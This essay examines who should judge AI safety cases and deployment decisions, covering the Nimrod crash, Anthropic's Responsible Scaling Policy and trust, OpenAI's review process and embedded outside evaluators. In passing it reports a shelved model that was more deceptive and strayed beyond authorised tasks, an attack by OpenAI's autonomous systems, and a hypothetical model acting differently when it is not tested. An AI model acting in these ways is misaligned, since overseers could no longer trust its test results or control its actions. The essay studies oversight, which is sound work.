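# Who should judge AI safety cases and deployment decisions

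## What a safety case is and why someone must judge it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. According to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, Britain's Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 required nuclear operators to produce them, and offshore oil companies had to do the same from 1992, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, notes that new defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain need a safety case before approval.

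By 2024, AI developers and governments had taken up the idea. A company deploys a powerful model it has trained when it releases the model to the public or puts it to use internally. Before either happens, someone has to adjudicate the safety case, which means deciding whether the argument for the model's safety is good enough. The candidates are the company itself, outside evaluators and auditors, and governments.

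### From draft to decision

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four components:

- The objectives fix what "safe enough" means. In the authors' illustrative sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the model has a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
- The arguments are a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objectives. The sketch uses an "inability argument": the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it lacks each of a list of dangerous capabilities.
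- The evidence supports the claims. It includes test results, consultations with experts and reports from outsiders who have attacked the model to find its weaknesses.
- The scope states when the argument holds. In the sketch, the public reaches the model only through an online interface that another AI system monitors, and the developer must write a new case once later improvements use up a built-in allowance.

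A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe. It must explain why its evidence is enough, so good test results alone are not a safety case. A developer that shows it followed its own safety policy must also justify that policy, for example by showing why a model below its chosen capability thresholds poses acceptable risk.

The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board of directors, regulator or other decision-maker then decides whether to proceed. When a company runs the whole process itself, one team writes the case, a second team reviews it and senior management decides. In nuclear power, a regulator must approve the case before it grants a licence. Buhl and colleagues note that a regulator is sometimes both reviewer and decision-maker.

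Testing a model comes before judging its safety case, and the two are easy to confuse. An organisation that tests a model produces evidence for somebody else's argument. A reviewer looks for flaws in that argument, and only an adjudicator accepts or refuses the case. Many bodies that people call overseers of AI only test or review. An evaluator such as the nonprofit METR can publish a damning report on a model, and the developer can still release it.

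Fixed rules would make the adjudicator's job easier, since compliance with a clear rule is easy to check. But Buhl and colleagues doubt that anyone can write good rules yet for systems that change this fast and that nobody understands mechanistically. Safety cases are more flexible, but reviewing them takes judgement, so a great deal depends on the reviewer. Weak cases will sometimes pass, and there is more room for undue favours. Practitioners in other industries mostly consider safety cases effective, but the empirical evidence is thin, and critics have long complained that they give false assurance.

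### Bowman's argument for outside adjudicators

Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, took up this problem in *The Checklist* (2024), an essay on what an AI developer must do for the arrival of broadly superhuman AI to go well. The essay gave his personal view, and he warned that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy for assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its models. For models with near-human autonomy, Bowman did not expect the company to be able to say in advance which tests a system would have to pass. He expected it to commit instead to writing a safety case that met some high-level criteria. Without fixed tests, it matters more who judges whether the safety case is good enough.

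Bowman's interim answer used the "three lines of defence" model from risk management. The first line is the people who do the work, in this case the teams that build the safeguards. The second is internal checkers, which at Anthropic were the Compliance team for security and the Alignment Stress-Testing team for other technical safety measures. They sceptically assessed any claim the company was about to rely on and gave a second sign-off on important discretionary decisions. Bowman thought the stress-testers' main difficulty was staying close enough to daily work to understand it without contributing so much that they ended up assessing themselves.

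The board of directors was the third line, supported by outside partners and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and elect a majority of the directors. The board was ultimately responsible for approving high-stakes decisions such as deploying a new frontier model. Its claim to independence was that its members had not developed or carried out the plans they were judging.

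Bowman expected the board to find the right experts and decide reasonably. He worried more about whether anyone else could follow the process and trust it. He thought the obvious remedy was for Anthropic to commit to defer to specific third parties, possibly including government bodies, as these were established and gained the technical capacity to judge.

Behind this proposal stands what he called the LeCun Test, after Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a well-known sceptic about catastrophic AI risk. Suppose another frontier developer adopts a copy of Anthropic's RSP as binding policy, and puts someone in charge of it who thinks the safety concerns are mostly nonsense. If the policy is well written, outsiders should still expect that developer to behave safely, or at least to fail in a visible and accountable way. Bowman compared this with SOC 2, a common cybersecurity standard,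 which gives real protection even to a firm that never expects an attack. (An independent accounting firm issues a SOC 2 report, which makes the comparison a better argument for outside judges than he let on.)

Bowman found it hard to see how the RSP and its surrounding structures could pass the test without deference to third parties. He gave only the conclusion, but the reasoning is not hard to supply. If the sceptic's company adopted Anthropic's three lines, its stress-testers would look for little and find little, and its directors would hear no alarm and sign. Everyone would have followed the policy, and outsiders couldn't tell that signature from one that followed months of honest doubt. Self-adjudication works only as well as the people doing it, and the test is designed not to count on good people.

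He called the need for such bodies the most urgent safety-related issue that Anthropic could not directly address. Ideally there would be several, trusted so widely across ideological lines that a developer who avoided all of them would look highly suspicious. He argued that Anthropic could do very little to create them, because an adjudicator must have no conflicts of interest with the firms it judges, and a body that Anthropic had founded or paid for would have one from the start.

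Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, strongly agreed about the need in a reply to the essay, but thought it excused Anthropic too easily. He suggested that Anthropic could encourage some prospective employees to start or join outside organisations instead, give would-be adjudicators better access to its models, and be more open about the details of its safety cases. These steps seem to answer Bowman's point fairly well, because none of them requires the company to choose its own judge. Greenblatt also doubted that the board was a real third line. He expected that, by default, Anthropic's leadership would persuade the directors to defer to experts who already agreed with the leadership.

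### What the essay leaves to institutions

Greenblatt's larger objection concerned the last stage of the plan, when models are broadly superhuman. Bowman listed no tasks for that stage because he expected governments and other important organisations to be so involved by then that the company would have few major decisions left to make. Greenblatt read this as a plan to solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and then hand over to the government, which he thought was insufficient. Officials will probably ask the people now writing such plans what to do, so if those people have no plan for this stage, the government may not have one either. It might then simply build far more capable systems as fast as it could. Greenblatt wanted a delay of perhaps five years or more before anyone built such systems, and an argument that the final outcome would be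 acceptable.

Wei Dai, another commenter, wrote that the essay leaves hard philosophical questions to an "outside consensus" or to "institutions or processes" without addressing whether these would be up to the task or how developers could help them. He also asked why anyone should believe that developers, or the parts of government able to coerce them, would steer powerful AI well and resist being corrupted by power.

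The essay contains a partial answer to each. It made deference to third parties conditional on their first acquiring enough technical capacity. In the closing lines, Bowman wanted the largest decisions to go to institutions, perhaps ones that do not exist yet, with "the democratic legitimacy, and the wisdom, to make them well". That sets a standard for choosing a judge but does not explain how to get one, or what to do if the models arrive first. Technical capacity is also narrower than what Wei Dai was asking for, because a body might be excellent at finding the flaw in a safety case and have no special competence to say how much risk a society should accept, or in exchange for what.

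### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of an RAF Nimrod in 2006 bears on whether separate authors, reviewers and deciders are enough. On 2 September the reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling, seeped into a bay in the fuselage and reached a hot air duct. The design flaws responsible were introduced between 1969 and 1989, and a safety case for the whole fleet, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, should have caught them. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

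BAE Systems, the contractor, wrote the first two phases of the case. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence accepted the work. This arrangement was sound on paper, but the Review's executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes failings by all three.

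BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire hazard from the duct was marked as both. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. Some of the finished work was also wrong. As the Military Aviation Authority recounts, the case listed a fire detection and suppression system that the bay did not have. It also stated that the duct carried hot air only during engine start, when it did so throughout the flight. The case put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 operational aircraft were leaking about once a fortnight. Ground crew could have quickly corrected the estimate, but in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said that nobody at the Nimrod's home base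 had helped draw up the case and very few there knew of it.

QinetiQ, the reviewer, never clarified its role, sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, and signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports.

The ministry's project team had given the task to a relatively junior person and did not read the reports carefully either. According to Haddon-Cave, sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. In the third phase, the team took over as author, classified the outstanding risks itself and marked the fatal one "Tolerable". (The speech describes the case as "entirely outsourced", which is true only of the earlier phases.) The team that should have rejected the case was now writing it, and no one else was in place to reject it.

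BAE Systems replied that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The physical cause matters less here than the assumption Haddon-Cave found in all three organisations, that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork, and all three signed it without examining that assumption. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, still names confirmation bias, after-the-fact assurance and paperwork exercises as weaknesses of current practice.

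Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them, with changes. He proposed to rename them "Risk Cases", bring the writing in-house with a major role for those who fly and maintain the aircraft, and place the whole regime under an independent airworthiness authority. This is compatible with Bowman's proposal, because people close to a system can write its safety case while someone else makes the final judgement. AI is harder to judge, though. Ordinary care would have been enough to find the Nimrod's hazard, but Buhl and colleagues say that reliable methods of assuring safety do not yet exist for much more capable AI systems, so an adjudicator could read every page and still have no good grounds for approval.

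### Five questions for an adjudicator

The Nimrod's failures and the argument over Bowman's essay suggest five questions to ask any body that offers to judge an AI safety case.

1. What can it see? QinetiQ had reports that it left unread, but it also sat in meetings where BAE Systems concealed the number of open hazards. A judge who works from the author's summary cannot find what the author omitted.
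2. Does it understand what it sees? The Military Aviation Authority, drawing on the safety engineer Tim Kelly, treats building a safety case and criticising one as different skills, and warns that organisations often overlook the second.
3. Whom does it depend on, for money, access or appointments? Formal ties do not settle the matter. The Nimrod inquiry had no statutory powers, sat in Ministry of Defence premises and borrowed some of the ministry's staff, yet Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thought its conclusions left no doubt about its independence.
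4. What does its verdict bind? A regulator might receive safety cases with no power to restrict deployment, or might refuse a licence. It might also use the case after an accident, to decide whether the developer was negligent.
5. Why should others accept it? This is the question of legitimacy, meaning acceptance by the people a decision affects that the body has the right to make it. Expertise alone will not supply that, and a competent verdict from a body that half the public thinks the industry has captured would leave Bowman's original problem where it was.

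## Decisions inside the company: executives, boards and Anthropic's trust

In Bowman's 2024 account, Anthropic's board had the final say on deploying a new frontier model. By 2026, two executives made that decision, and the board normally heard about it afterwards. The current rules appear to be version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026.

### The procedure in version 3.4

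The policy relies on the Risk Report, a document in which Anthropic argues how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. Each report covers every model the public can use, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and the procedure has five steps:

1. The company's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report.
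2. Other staff criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The report and the comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether any deployment or development plans that depend on it can go ahead.
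4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
5. If "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger, given the risks that other developers' models pose anyway.

The exception in the last step is well chosen, because if every developer justifies its models by pointing to its rivals' models, they can all go ahead while the total risk keeps growing. But the procedure doesn't specify who decides whether this marginal argument plays a "major role", so presumably the two executives do. The exception also doesn't cover a finding that the risk is low in absolute terms. That finding could be wrong, and the chief executive and RSO can accept it without anyone else's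 approval.

Neither the chief executive nor the RSO is independent in the sense Bowman meant when he called the board a third line of defence. The chief executive runs the company whose plans are under review. The RSO oversees the policy's implementation, interprets it in doubtful cases and proposes changes to it. The board supervises both, and the policy does not prevent it from reversing their decision. But the decision stands if the directors do nothing, so they do not have to form a view of the report as they would if their approval were required.

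Anthropic also does not have to publish a new Risk Report with every release, although it must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks, so the public argument for safety can come after the model is deployed. In the next Risk Report, the company reviews how it decided to deploy such models and whether the decision still seems reasonable.

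Several other rules make it harder for the executives to hide a bad decision. At least 200 employees receive the full, unredacted report. Before version 3.4, the policy promised this to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a lightly redacted copy. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgements were right. The employees who receive the full report may be the best of these checks, because many will know the work well enough to notice an omission, but they have no vote on the outcome.

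Anthropic must also bring in an external reviewer when a report covers models that have crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research and redactions prevent outsiders from assessing its conclusions. In an amended filing for its share sale, dated 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The requirement may therefore apply to the next heavily redacted report, but the reviewer would only comment on the report, and the executives would still make the decision.

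Anthropic does not present these arrangements as ideal. Its policy now calls for strong arguments that a future model is safe, instead of listing the tests the model must pass. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. It writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and determine which companies must make a case for safety and which cases are adequate. Until then, auditors and standards bodies might do some of this work by voluntary agreement.

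This is very close to what Bowman wanted, and it is now in Anthropic's official policy, but among the recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The policy does contain some promises to delay development. One applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, and another if it has strong evidence that all such competitors can make strong safety arguments. Anthropic judges for itself whether the evidence is good enough.

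Version 3.0, which introduced this approach in February 2026, divided outside readers. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice, but said the change's benefit would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that its basic design principle is flexibility. These judgements are compatible, because a flexible policy may well be more honest while also giving more power to the people who apply it. It therefore matters more who can remove those people.

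### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the Trust, describes it as the company's main addition to this standard form. In an ordinary company, shareholders choose the directors and may soon replace those who put the public first. The Trust gives much of that choice to people with no money at stake. Anthropic writes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have the right incentives when their decisions would have consequences far beyond the company.

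The Trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The Trust holds a single "Class T" share, which pays nothing but lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors.

That power is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's share filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions, which it can do mainly indirectly. The company must notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the Trust could then try to block them through the directors it has chosen. The clearest veto the Trust itself holds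 is over Risk Reports that rely on marginal risk.

In October 2026, the Trust had not even chosen a majority of the sitting directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) counted seven board seats. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, and holders of preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had four seats but had filled only three, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. The fourth had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Because Dario Amodei could break a tie, the Trust's directors would have lost if the board had split along those lines.

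Version 3.2 of the RSP, in April 2026, gave the trustees the power to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report. It also requires Anthropic to get their approval for its choice of reviewers and to brief them regularly on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses.

These powers matter partly because of who the trustees are. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four, with one seat empty:

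- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine, a former foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain, heads a think tank on defence and security, the Center for a New American Security.
- Ben Bernanke, who joined in June 2026, is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist and a member of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. His appointment, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported in October, brought in the only natural scientist of the four.

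Anthropic intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees cover the last three areas well, but none has made a career in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the Trust still looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

A former Federal Reserve chairman does not need Anthropic's approval, and governments and newspapers would notice if he resigned from the trust in protest. A safety researcher who resigned for equally good reasons might get little attention outside the field. Bowman wanted judges whom people would trust across ideological lines, and trustees like these come closer to that than a panel of specialists would. However, the trustees choose their own successors, so nobody outside the trust appoints them.

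A trustee's standing does not help them find the flaw in a technical argument. Suppose a Risk Report relies on a model's good behaviour in tests, but the model behaves differently when it doesn't detect a test. A layperson could read the report without seeing the problem. The power to request an external review is a sensible remedy, since judges also hear experts on matters they don't understand. But the trustees have to suspect that something is wrong before they ask, and their regular briefings come from the company. Greenblatt's worry that management would steer the board towards like-minded experts also applies here, because Anthropic selects the reviewer, although the trustees can refuse its choice. An AI safety specialist in the empty fifth seat would reduce both problems.

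### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic went public in November 2026. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and the shares now trade on Nasdaq, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

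Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, divides control among five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One vote per share, 49.9% of general votes in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, through one share |
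| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

The co-founders' share gives them control of most shareholder votes, including elections for the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Issuing more stock cannot dilute this control. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the Trust's share has no expiry date.

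The founders apparently cannot use their 50.1% to dismiss the Trust's directors on their own, but Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Before the offering, people worried about the investors instead. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust. When loops looked for this power in the company's pre-IPO certificate of incorporation, it was not there. Under the certificate, converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of shareholders. The means of removing the Trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement.

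On 7 October 2026 the trust agreement was still secret, and so was a voting agreement that may restrict which directors the Trust can appoint. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) discusses the 33 exhibits filed with the S-1, but it is unclear whether the trust agreement is one of them. The missing details matter because a Trust that shareholders can remove only by near-unanimous vote is much stronger than one that a few large holders can end after a disagreement.

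Critics have complained about this for years. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the offering, argues that Anthropic has never publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders dislike. Since the share sale, outside investors have less than half the general votes, so they are a smaller threat to the Trust than they were, while the founders are a larger one. Dario Amodei decides with the RSO whether a Risk Report is adequate, sits on the board that hears of the decision, and belongs to the group that could help overrule the Trust if it objected.

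Because the Trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which need not have an independent nominations and governance committee. According to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose current members are Narasimhan and Liddell. Neither is an AI specialist, and the Trust appears to have chosen both.

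The Trust's newer powers are easier to take away because they come from the RSP, which the board can amend on a proposal from the chief executive and RSO. The board must consult the Trust but does not need its consent. The trustees could replace their directors in response, but the change might already be in force by then.

In its defence, Anthropic says the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and that their votes protect the company from investors who would put profit first. It has also planned for their departure. Once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which companies once commonly used to resist hostile takeovers. If the Trust's share passed to someone who did not accept the mission, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. Anthropic says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances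 change".

There is a reasonable argument for some kind of override. Five people who choose their own successors and answer to nobody could make serious mistakes, and a trust that no one could remove would have its own legitimacy problem. This argument supports an override with published conditions, preferably held by people whose decisions the Trust doesn't have to check. loops asked Anthropic to publish both agreements, which seems to be the least that outsiders need before they can rely on the Trust.

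Legal experts in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the company's structure leaves it wide leeway to decide for itself how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly.

### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

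OpenAI also leaves the final decision to executives. An internal Safety Advisory Group first reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, and a board committee oversees the process. One advantage over Anthropic's procedure is that a standing group has to make a recommendation. Leadership can go against it, but overruling a named body is harder to do quietly than ignoring one critical comment among many.

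In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it has introduced safety cases and now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Reviewing models before internal use is an improvement on reviewing them only before release, because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company long before any customer sees it.

OpenAI's internal process also recently blocked a release. The company had planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that it had dropped the plan. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

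OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a highly competitive market, and its stated reason was the model's behaviour, not a lack of demand or computing power. This is good evidence that companies don't always approve their own products. OpenAI also says its stricter requirements are slowing releases in general.

Outsiders could confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra did not come out on schedule and that another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November. They had to rely on OpenAI's own account and press reports for the reason, and could not learn from either how far below the standard the model fell or whether the standard was demanding. Even a lax process would have stopped the model if it was bad enough. It would also help to know whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended withholding the model or leadership decided this independently, and how close GPT-6.2 was to completion at the time, since shelving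 a model is much easier when its replacement is only weeks away.

Outsiders could see the refusal only because OpenAI had planned a public launch. If OpenAI refused to let its own staff use a model, or let them use it despite similar test results, no missed release date would alert anyone outside the company.

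## Outside evaluators and auditors

An outside evaluator working inside an AI company can learn about models the company never releases, and about refusals the public could not infer from a missed launch date. By autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Each company negotiated what the evaluators could see and publish, and no known terms let an evaluator stop a release.

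### External review under Anthropic's policy

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it will work towards regular public reviews of its Risk Reports by outside organisations. It treats this as an experiment, because no well-established bodies or procedures exist for such work.

Reviewers must have significant experience testing models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies, and should know how such tests can mislead. They also need reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on it and similar companies. Taken literally, this rule would allow a firm that earns 90% of its income from AI developers.

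The conflict-of-interest rules are stricter. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and the managers above them cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and managers also cannot be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at the company. The rules do not mention friendships, past employment or the hope of a future job at Anthropic, which are probably more common ties in such a small field.

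A reviewer receives Anthropic's Risk Report within a week of its delivery to the board and the Trust, which must approve the choice of reviewer. By then, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. Anthropic asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days, and hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and Trust consider the report.

The outside reviewer has good access, because Anthropic can withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer comments on the evidence and reasoning, explains any disagreements, recommends ways to reduce risk and judges whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. The reviewer can publish any criticism, including of how Anthropic handled the review, as long as it doesn't reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

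Anthropic must hold a review if the Trust requests one. Otherwise, a review is required only when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, the policy's term for one past the threshold for automated AI research. The chief executive, the RSO, the board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions are heavy enough, so the executives cannot block a review by calling the redactions minor.

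In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. The section argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but METR found that the report did not adequately support this. The report relied on a survey of how staff used the model. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion.

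METR accepted it anyway because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. This criticism was useful, but METR could only correct the argument for a model that was already in use. An adjudicator who expected the safety case to prove its own conclusion would have sent it back before anyone relied on it.

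### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is not enough, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems that involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of a final version could not have caught it.

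After details of the attack became public, both companies promised outsiders much deeper access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks, which overstates their power, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank.

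OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, in which AI companies pledged to use external evaluators, but did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

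Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plans for all four. The table compares them with the METR assessment that Anthropic hosted from August to October.

| Evaluator and host | Task | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Estimate how much AI is speeding up AI research, over eleven weeks | Internal test scores, training metrics and staff interviews, but no direct use of unreleased models | Anthropic can redact any non-public information |
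| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Investigate whether models try to subvert human control, with six staff for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and pre-approved employees | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
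| Transluce at OpenAI | Check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour, over six weeks | A few models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training by studying the inside of models | Model internals | Goodfire will publish findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

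Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse too much.

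The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but the public will learn nothing about it from the report. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes there. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release, but Transluce has no vote in the committee's decisions.

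Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can publish what it learns in discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Goodfire's work is harder to call an audit. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it belongs more to the first line of defence than to the third.

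Several safety researchers were disappointed, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

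Access to ordinary conversation with staff matters because it helps evaluators learn what to ask for. The team that wrote the Nimrod safety case never asked the ground crew about fuel leaks. An evaluator who sees only an agreed list of documents could miss something equally obvious to the staff.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants outside assessors to examine its safety cases directly, checking whether the evidence is sound and whether teams followed the conditions in the safety case. The company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security hole that others could exploit, but if the problem is a flaw in the argument for releasing a model, a delay could keep the criticism from the public until after the release.

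### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best available example of what a well-informed outsider can do. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

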